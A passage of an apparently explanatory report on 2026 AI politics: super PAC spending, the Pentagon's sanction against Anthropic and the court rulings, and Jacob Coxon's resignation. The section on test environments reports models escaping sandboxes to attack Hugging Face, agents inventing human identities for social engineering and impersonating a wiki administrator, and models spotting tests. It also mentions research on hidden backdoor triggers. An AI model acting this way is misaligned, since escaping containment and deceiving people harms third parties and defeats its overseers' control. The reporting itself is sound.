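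| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |
| Colorado, 8th district | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |

In these contests, Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of its four attempts, and the Public First network in two of its four. The winner's party explains the results better than the AI money does. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats took both houses of Congress that night. A Democrat won every contest in the table that included one, and the only Republican winner faced an independent.

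In South Carolina, the money may have hurt the candidate it was meant to help, because Andrews used it against her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Persuasion or a threat?

American law protects this kind of spending. The Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* (2010) that government may not limit what corporations spend independently on election speech, and a lower court's ruling that year led to super PACs. Warning a politician that you will campaign against them is also legal. Trade unions and gun owners often do it, and legislators would hardly be accountable if nobody could threaten to vote them out over their laws.

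If the campaign against Bores counts as suppression, the same standard should apply to his allies. The Public First network spent $600,000 against a sitting congressman in Colorado. It also tells candidates, in effect, that they can expect help if they support AI safety laws.

The campaign did not silence Bores either. Millions of dollars' worth of advertising supported him, and he later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Replying would have been much harder for a legislator without rich allies.

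The argument that this spending is suppression rests on its effect on other legislators. Bores warned that it would deter them from trying to regulate AI. Larsen said he joined the race because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates who seek common-sense regulation". Kovacevich, who is not on Bores's side, also thinks such campaigns are partly meant as a signal. He thinks Leading the Future is telling politicians that they will become targets if they push for AI regulation without the industry's input.

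The choice of target fits that reading. Leading the Future spent money against Bores, although Lasher had co-sponsored the same Act. A group that wanted to make an example of someone would target the law's best-known sponsor, but a group that thought Bores would be the more effective advocate of AI regulation in Congress would also target him.

A commercial arguing that the RAISE Act would hurt New York's economy responds to Bores's position, and voters can judge the argument. One about Bankman-Fried or Palantir gives voters information about the candidate but doesn't address anything he said about AI. Another legislator who saw it would learn more about the political risk of sponsoring such a bill than about any flaws in the Act.

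None of this proves that the network made a threat. In its mission statement, the network promises to oppose people who support a certain agenda, and most political groups could make the same promise. Larsen and Bores were describing their opponents during a campaign.

Such a campaign deters people less when more of them take the same risk. With $20 million left, Leading the Future could pay for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. If only two legislators sponsor strict AI laws, both can expect to be targets, but if 50 do, each has about a 4% chance of being one. A legislator who expects colleagues to join in has much less to fear than one who acts alone, and the first few sponsors take most of the risk.

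Carson says his network exists partly to reduce that fear. He told NOTUS he wanted candidates to know that they needn't expect "the Death Star" on their doorstep if they engage with AI policy. His account of the fear also helps him raise money. In June Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, and its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

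### Whether lawmakers changed course

Hochul weakened the RAISE Act and signed it about a month after the super PAC Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. She was also facing an election in 2026. But the weaker version followed a California law enacted in September 2025, and President Trump was trying to curb state AI laws at the same time. Hochul also could have vetoed the Act but signed it. The timing is consistent with pressure from the super PAC but is weak evidence of it.

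Wiener also changed course, before Leading the Future existed. After Newsom's veto, he introduced SB 53, which relies on published safety plans and incident reports and does not prohibit releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. He needed a bill Newsom would sign, which is an ordinary reason for a legislator to compromise.

Other politicians did not back down. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* describes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs during his state Senate campaign, won his June primary and said he would keep working on AI. In Manhattan, Lasher promised to pursue much the same agenda as the man he had beaten.

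By July 2026, Republicans in Congress had tried and failed several times to override state AI laws, which was what the industry most wanted. Carson told CNBC that he was seeing more AI bills, which he attributed to growing concern about the most powerful models. This suggests fear of super PACs had not stopped legislators in general, though there might have been more bills, or stricter ones, without the spending.

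The cryptocurrency industry offers some evidence that campaign money can change what Congress does. Fairshake and its allies spent over $130 million in 2024 and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. Congress then passed a law on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency) that the industry wanted. Trump and many Republicans already favoured such a law, so the spending can't fully explain why it passed.

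In 2026 the industry spent another $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White thinks much of Fairshake's influence came from legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to be afraid. Legislators considering sponsoring an AI safety law could conclude the same about Leading the Future, although any who dropped a bill before November did so without knowing that Brown would win.

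## The Pentagon's sanction against Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term from laws against sabotage. Officials said they were protecting national security, while Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its public position on AI safety.

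### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Neither side in the lawsuit disputes that Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out the two uses, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical way to stop it.

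In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

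Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. So the dispute was mostly about whether a supplier could add its own limits to those in the law. The question matters in practice if Amodei is right that the law has gaps.

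Both sides argued their positions publicly. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. The order appeared under a heading that contrasted "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Amodei published an essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February.

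On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei announced on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

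Trump posted his order a little over an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out its products. Hegseth then posted that Anthropic had delivered "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this declaration would have barred an airline that sold seats to the army from using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

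### What a supply chain risk designation does

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3 under two laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that attackers could tamper with military computer systems through the companies that supply them. The law defines the risk as one of an "adversary" sabotaging such a system, tampering with its functions or otherwise undermining it. Pentagon instructions from 2012 mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the label usually goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments.

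A designation under the 2010 law excludes a company from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command troops. It doesn't bind other agencies or stop defence contractors from using the company's products in unrelated work. Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic therefore had no basis in this law, and the government later conceded that no statute authorised it.

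Companies can challenge decisions under the second law, which dates from 2018, only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in that court and one before Lin in San Francisco.

### The government's reasons

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic's terms would give the company an "operational veto". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 to call them for permission if it ever needed an exception. On this argument, a commander facing a swarm of drones can't wait for a company's permission. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America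 First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

That is a good reason to buy from another company, which Anthropic agreed the Pentagon could do, but it doesn't show a risk of sabotage. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the company gave undisputed evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

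The second fear is more plausible. In 2024, Anthropic's own researchers trained a model to behave well until a hidden trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it, but its tests could miss a trigger like that. But any AI supplier could plant one, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. The government singled out Anthropic because it did not trust the company, partly because of what Anthropic had said in public.

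Officials also did not act as if they feared a saboteur. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "we are very close here". In April, Anthropic gave government agencies access to Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it.

### The legal test for retaliation

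The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for protected speech. Someone who sues over it must show three things:

1. They engaged in speech that the Constitution protects.
2. Officials then did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again.
3. The speech was a substantial motivating factor in what the officials did.

If the plaintiff shows all three, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

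On the first point, the government argued that contract talks are not speech. Anthropic had no constitutional right to sell to the Pentagon on its own terms, but Lin held that explaining its limits, privately and publicly, was protected speech on a matter of public concern. She cited *NRA v. Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about officials who targeted a speaker's business relationships.

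The government did not dispute the second point, that the full sanctions would deter an ordinary person from speaking. A minor slight would not meet that standard, and the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment* quotes the Supreme Court's example of a supervisor's frown. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

Causation is usually the hardest to prove. No known internal message shows why OpenAI issued its subpoenas, for example. But Michael had put his reasons in writing. He said the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew further when it engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also complained that it had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment the day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin concluded that Anthropic's speech was a substantial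 motive.

Michael's memo also gave reasons unrelated to speech, so the government could still argue that it would have imposed the same sanctions if Anthropic had refused quietly. Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum supports that argument, because it made the threat depend on Anthropic's answer about the contract. Lin was unconvinced because the limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and officials mentioned the designation only after the dispute had reached the press.

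Fear of sabotage is also hard to reconcile with the ultimatum. If accepting the terms would have spared Anthropic, officials can't have been very worried about sabotage, since signing a contract doesn't prevent it. The government could argue that signing would have restored trust, but its lawyers told Lin that the risk existed whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. She took this as a concession that signing would not have spared Anthropic.

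The breadth of the sanctions is further evidence against the government. Anthropic's refusal might explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its weapons systems, but not why the Treasury had to stop using it. Officials may have wanted leverage, since a company about to lose all its federal business has more reason to accept a contract term. Michael's email fits that motive as well as it fits retaliation. Lin thought instead that the government was willing to make a quiet deal once it had made a public example of Anthropic.

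### What the courts decided

On March 26, Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law while the case before her continued. Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, in an order excerpted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

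Lin's final ruling, on August 27, mostly favored Anthropic. She found that the sanctions were unlawful retaliation, that officials had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand, and that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that both judges had stressed how unpredictable AI models are at a hearing in May, where Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen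 LeCraft Henderson dissented from the ruling.

| Measure | What it ordered | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post | Military contractors may do no business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2010 law | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic from national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
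| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in defence work | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different measures and different laws. Keeping one supplier out of military systems is easier to justify than ordering the whole government to drop it. But the judges also disagreed about the Constitution. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, while Lin found that officials including Hegseth had violated the First Amendment.

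On October 13, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, Anthropic could therefore sell Claude to other federal agencies, but its models were still barred from defence work.

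### The link to catastrophic risk

The dispute began over contract terms, not human extinction. Anthropic had warned about catastrophic AI risk for years while the Pentagon gave it security clearances and contracts. The government told Lin that it acted only after the company refused to drop its limits. This is good evidence that the warnings alone did not cause the sanction.

They may still have made Anthropic a more attractive target. In his post, Hegseth mocked the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people work on catastrophic AI risk. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, had already accused Anthropic of fearmongering. In an internal memo leaked in March, Amodei told staff that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly because the company supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. Amodei had an obvious interest in that explanation,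 and Michael did not include it among the reasons in his own memo.

The case bears more directly on developers' warnings about their own products. Amodei told a customer, and then the public, that his company's product was not reliable enough for lethal use. Developers know the most about how their models fail, and they will be slower to disclose those failures if a customer as powerful as the Pentagon may treat disclosure as disloyalty.

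### Did other companies become more cautious?

The sanctions frightened businesses. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Four technology trade groups told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. These fears are mostly about contracts, but they might also lead a company to avoid criticising the Pentagon.

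In a public court filing, 38 employees of major AI companies warned Lin that the sanctions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. The sanctions had not stopped these employees from speaking publicly. The trade groups also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). A company can object through a trade group without drawing as much attention to itself, so the brief does not show whether the groups' members would have objected under their own names.

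The court record does not identify any company that withdrew a public statement or a safety paper because of the sanctions. The government pointed out that Anthropic had kept speaking, but Lin replied that her injunction had been shielding the company from most of the harm. Silence from Anthropic's competitors would be hard to attribute to the sanctions. Before imposing any sanction, Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

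## The resignation of Jacob Coxon and the warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives while it was waiting for the D.C. Circuit to rule on its dispute with the Pentagon. His posts of September 8, 2026 reached far more people than earlier warnings from inside AI companies. Colleagues quickly agreed with him in public, while critics questioned his experience, sanity and motives.

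### Models that left their test environments

Developers often test new models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them away from real systems. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

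Moody (2026) describes two further incidents in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*. During tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, AI agents invented human identities and used them for social engineering (tricking people into giving help or access). In the other, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. On May 26 they began making some edits under what looked like an administrator's name, with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e". OpenAI apparently knew about this months before the public did.

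Moody objects to calling these agents "rogue", because the word makes software sound like a rebellious person. An agent may well leave a sandbox only because that helps it finish its task. But this isn't very reassuring, since a sandbox that can't contain such an agent would probably not contain one whose goal was to escape.

### Seven posts on X

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. In seven posts on X, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that neither was acting responsibly. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who chose their words "to sound sensible" in the press admitted their fear in private. He wrote that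 Anthropic understood the stakes but thought it had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains that Coxon failed to say what anyone should do about the danger. In his sixth post, however, Coxon did suggest that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He didn't say who would impose the ban or what would end it.

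The Associated Press reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of people was probably smaller, because X counts views and one person can account for several. By September 13 the first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026). Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI over safety in 2024 had reached 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had reached about 1 million.

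The reaction surprised some journalists because Coxon, as he acknowledged, was not revealing any secrets. In *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, Pearl (2026) reports that Coxon attributed the reaction to timing, because the sandbox escapes were recent news. paddo thinks the replies mattered more, since the companies' staff had stayed silent after earlier resignations. The view counts give that explanation some support. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon posted. By September 10, his reply had 40 million views, compared with 24 million for Coxon's post, which it quoted.

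### Colleagues who agreed

Hubinger wrote, "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects similar posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, said the fear was common among her peers. Her colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. At OpenAI, Jason Wolfe called the pace of development "frankly terrifying", though he gave no probability of extinction. He had earlier objected to lumping critics together as "doomers". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution".

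Alex Turner, a researcher who had left DeepMind in June, also spoke out, saying his job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai, another former DeepMind researcher, warned on September 14 that AI could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent it could be running out. Because both men had already left, their posts don't show whether DeepMind still restricts what its current staff say about extinction.

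Anthropic's first official response was a statement to CBS about "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further in an essay published on September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which opened with two of Coxon's concerns: AI that improves itself, "including at Anthropic", and the attack on Hugging Face. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

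Coxon and Amodei disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had argued that a private company should not be choosing its own pace at all. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, Anthropic would choose its own pace while outside evaluators watched. Sam Altman also promised that month to give such evaluators the kind of access employees have.

paddo concludes that agreeing with Coxon cost Amodei nothing. That seems too harsh, because a chief executive who says his industry's products could kill everyone gives legislators a reason to restrict them. Senator Bernie Sanders was already using such admissions to argue for a pause. But Amodei's agreement did not commit Anthropic to the temporary ban that Coxon had suggested.

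### Evidence, judgement and prediction

People who called the September warnings proof of danger and people who called them baseless were often talking about different claims, some of which are much easier to check than others.

| Claim | Who made it | Type of claim | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models left test environments and reached real systems | OpenAI and Anthropic | Documented event | Examine logs and ask the owners of the systems |
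| Models can tell when someone is testing them | Coxon | Observation | Repeat the tests |
| Many people building AI fear it could kill everyone | Coxon, Hubinger, Wang, Turner | Testimony about colleagues | Survey the staff anonymously |
| Nobody has a workable plan to control a superintelligence | Hubinger, Wang | Expert judgement | Ask independent experts to assess the companies' plans |
| The chance of extinction within a decade is over 10% | Hubinger | Prediction | No direct test in advance |

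Coxon's most serious accusation, that neither company was acting responsibly, is mainly a judgement about the race between them. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to happen because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped staff justify pushing ahead. He was not reporting a specific act of misconduct, so his posts would give an investigator little to examine.

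Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe is better supported, since several of them confirmed it under their own names. But their agreement is much weaker evidence that the belief is true, because colleagues share much of their information. Staff who thought Coxon was wrong also had less reason to post, since contradicting him would have meant arguing with colleagues in front of millions of people.

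The dates in these warnings also cause confusion. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) points out that Coxon said AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and worries about what happens when people repeat such a warning as a date. This quickly happened to Hubinger's estimate. It covered the next ten years, to 2036, but paddo summarized it as covering "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

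A forecast of extinction by 2030 also has to cover several steps. Developers would have to build a dangerous system by then, and it would have to defeat their safeguards and be able to kill everyone. Suppose a forecaster gives these steps chances of 50%, 20% and 10%. Multiplying them gives 1%, but that is the chance of extinction only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. A system that could defeat every safeguard would probably also be more capable than most of killing everyone, so judging each step separately could give far too low a number. Davila Montenegro warns against this kind of multiplication, and thinks a credible forecast should state its assumptions and say what evidence would change it. That is a lot to ask of a post on X, and neither Coxon's nor Hubinger's did it.

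### Calls for a pause and charges of hysteria

The day after Coxon resigned, Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had already been drafting it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually opposes regulating technology companies, called the posts "scary as hell".

Others dismissed the alarm. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, supposedly called Coxon's posts "outlandish", but paddo looked for an original source and found none. Trump began calling fears of AI a "hoax" the following week. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and suggests that working at a company full of believers had distorted Coxon's judgment.

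The insult contains a reasonable point about groupthink. People who spend every day with colleagues who expect superintelligence may stop noticing how much they are assuming. Groupthink could explain how clever people came to hold a false belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Many people who share the fear, such as Hinton and Bengio, work outside the companies. Hinton told the BBC that week that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction.

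*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, who was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Mills he had been at Anthropic for four months, though the Daily Caller reported that he joined in July, which would make it about two. Either way, he had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. This is a good reason to give less weight to his claims about Anthropic in particular, but it matters less now that Hubinger, who holds a senior post there, has said much the same.

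Zeteo criticizes from the opposite side, asking why the staff who agreed with Coxon took so long to say so and whether they bear some responsibility for the danger. Anthropic usually answers that more reckless companies would build the technology anyway. Thomas and Hubinger stayed at the company, while Coxon resigned because he no longer accepted that answer.

None of these critics threatened Coxon, so their attacks were counter-speech, including the insulting ones.

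### His shares and the public relations firm

Many people suspected that the warning was an advertisement for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon wrote in his posts that it was "not a marketing stunt". He told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, because he had left before any of his shares vested. Staff had to stay for six months before vesting began, and by his account he left two months short of that.

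This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because a man who wanted to profit from Anthropic's share price would have waited until he owned some shares. But Coxon still held equity in OpenAI. Attention to the power of AI might raise its value, though the ban he suggested would probably lower it. He also gained fame, and said he might go on to write independent commentary or work for an auditing agency. He may not have expected this much fame, since most earlier resignations had received little attention.

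Some people also suspected that somebody else had organised the warning. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. On September 10, Stauffer (2026) noted in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. The timing of the interview shows that Coxon planned his announcement, which is normal. The coincidence with the push for regulations is weak evidence, because by September 2026 there was nearly always a push for AI regulation somewhere.

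The claim that Coxon had professional help comes from Pirate Wires, a technology publication whose founder, Mike Solana, has worked for a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Pirate Wires announced its story on X on September 24. The next day, SmokingJoe (2026), a user of the conservative forum Free Republic, copied the announcement there in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Other appearances of the claim may therefore be repeating the same report.

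Pirate Wires, citing unnamed "familiar sources", says that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. It adds that he had insisted he was not working with any outside organisation. A source it describes as having direct knowledge said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, to overlap with Coxon's announcement.

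If the sources are right, it matters when the firm became involved. Coxon might have been telling the truth when he denied having outside help, and hired the firm later, when hundreds of journalists wanted to speak to him. The claim about Soares is more damaging because it implies that the firm knew of the resignation beforehand. But Soares could have had other reasons to give interviews that week, and the claim comes from a single anonymous source.

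Hiring a publicist is ordinary, and AI companies employ many. If Coxon misled the public about hiring one, that would be a fair reason to trust him less on matters that depend on his word, such as what executives told him in private. It would not cast doubt on the sandbox escapes, which the companies announced themselves, or on Hubinger's estimate. Pirate Wires reasonably says the public should know who is behind a warning that could affect regulation, and the same principle applies equally to the industry's unnamed donors.

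### Did anyone try to stop him?

It is not publicly clear what restrictions Coxon was under. Mills, Fortune and Pearl mention no ban on criticism, no legal threat and no attempt to take back his OpenAI equity. OpenAI and Anthropic had both said in 2024 that they were removing non-disparagement terms from their exit agreements, so he probably didn't have to agree to one when he left. He presumably still owed both companies confidentiality, as almost anyone who has trained their models would.

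His posts would have been hard to challenge under a confidentiality clause anyway, because they described his own judgement and the fears of colleagues, and included no model names or test results. A court might conceivably treat private conversations with executives as confidential, but a company that sued over them would be admitting they took place.

Anthropic also had practical reasons to leave Coxon alone. Its chief executive had said on television that he mostly agreed with him, and a lawsuit shortly before a share sale would have frightened investors and drawn more readers to the posts. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Either company could have sent Coxon a private warning that nobody has reported, but any such warning did not stop him from appearing on television.

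Whistleblower laws would have given Coxon little help if a company had acted against him. California's SB 53 probably doesn't cover most pretraining researchers, and it doesn't protect posts on X. His freedom to speak therefore seems to have depended on the companies' contracts and their unwillingness to fight him, both of which could be different for the next person who speaks out.

### The insiders who did not post

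Coxon's case shows that an insider at a frontier developer can say publicly that the company's work may kill everyone. The replies show that some insiders can say so and keep their jobs, at least for a while. However, these insiders shared their opinions, not unpublished evidence. An engineer who described how a particular model had failed a particular test would have faced a much higher risk of a lawsuit.

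Coxon also had less to lose than many colleagues. He was young, his skills were in great demand, and he had no vested shares in the company he was leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo had expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. A researcher on an American work visa who quits may have only 60 days to find another employer or leave the country. People in such positions may share Coxon's view but keep quiet, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff that autumn may have given them another reason to do so.

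The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the September replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal an opinion once they see others doing so. If he is right, some of the staff who replied had been holding back. Coxon said that executives wanted to sound sensible, so the staff may have been afraid of looking foolish rather than of being punished. Others had been saying the same thing for years to a much smaller audience.

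The number of people who speak publicly doesn't show how many are afraid to. Suppose that 500 people at each of two companies share Coxon's fears. At the first company, nobody is afraid to say so, but only 2% choose to, so ten people post. At the second, 400 are afraid and stay silent, and one in ten of the other 100 posts, so the public sees ten warnings from each company. An outside body could tell the companies apart by asking staff in an anonymous survey whether they had ever held back a warning, and why.

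## The US government's charge of conspiracy and foreign influence

The British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test models without relying on the companies' claims. Both dropped "safety" from the name in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". WIRED had reported in March that new instructions to the American institute's research partners no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness. Researchers could tell from these changes which words officials disliked, but work on the gravest risks continued. Both institutes still tested whether models could help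 with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the British one still studies how an AI might evade its overseers.

In 2026, American officials began to suggest that opposition to AI served a foreign power. Republicans in Congress said this in June about opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In September, President Trump attacked both people who fear that AI will destroy the world and people who don't want a data centre in their neighbourhood. Two days later, the Justice Department warned that unregistered foreign agents could go to prison, and some journalists concluded that the department was targeting AI's critics.

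### The June letters

In *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, Klippenstein (2026) published two letters from that June. In the first, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the White House and FBI director Kash Patel for a briefing on foreign campaigns to block American data centres. Committee chairman Brett Guthrie said that groups backed by the Chinese Communist Party "may be attempting" to influence decisions about the data centres.

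Days later Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general. Cotton cited "alarming reports" of a foreign network led by the Chinese Communist Party and wanted a full investigation. He complained that nobody in the network faced charges under FARA, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign principals to register.

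Cotton's main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American who made his fortune in technology and lives in Shanghai. Singham funds left-wing nonprofits in the United States, and Cotton alleged that the Chinese government was their "ultimate paymaster". The New York Times had reported in 2023 that Singham worked closely with China's state media operation. Singham told the newspaper that he took no instructions from any government or party.

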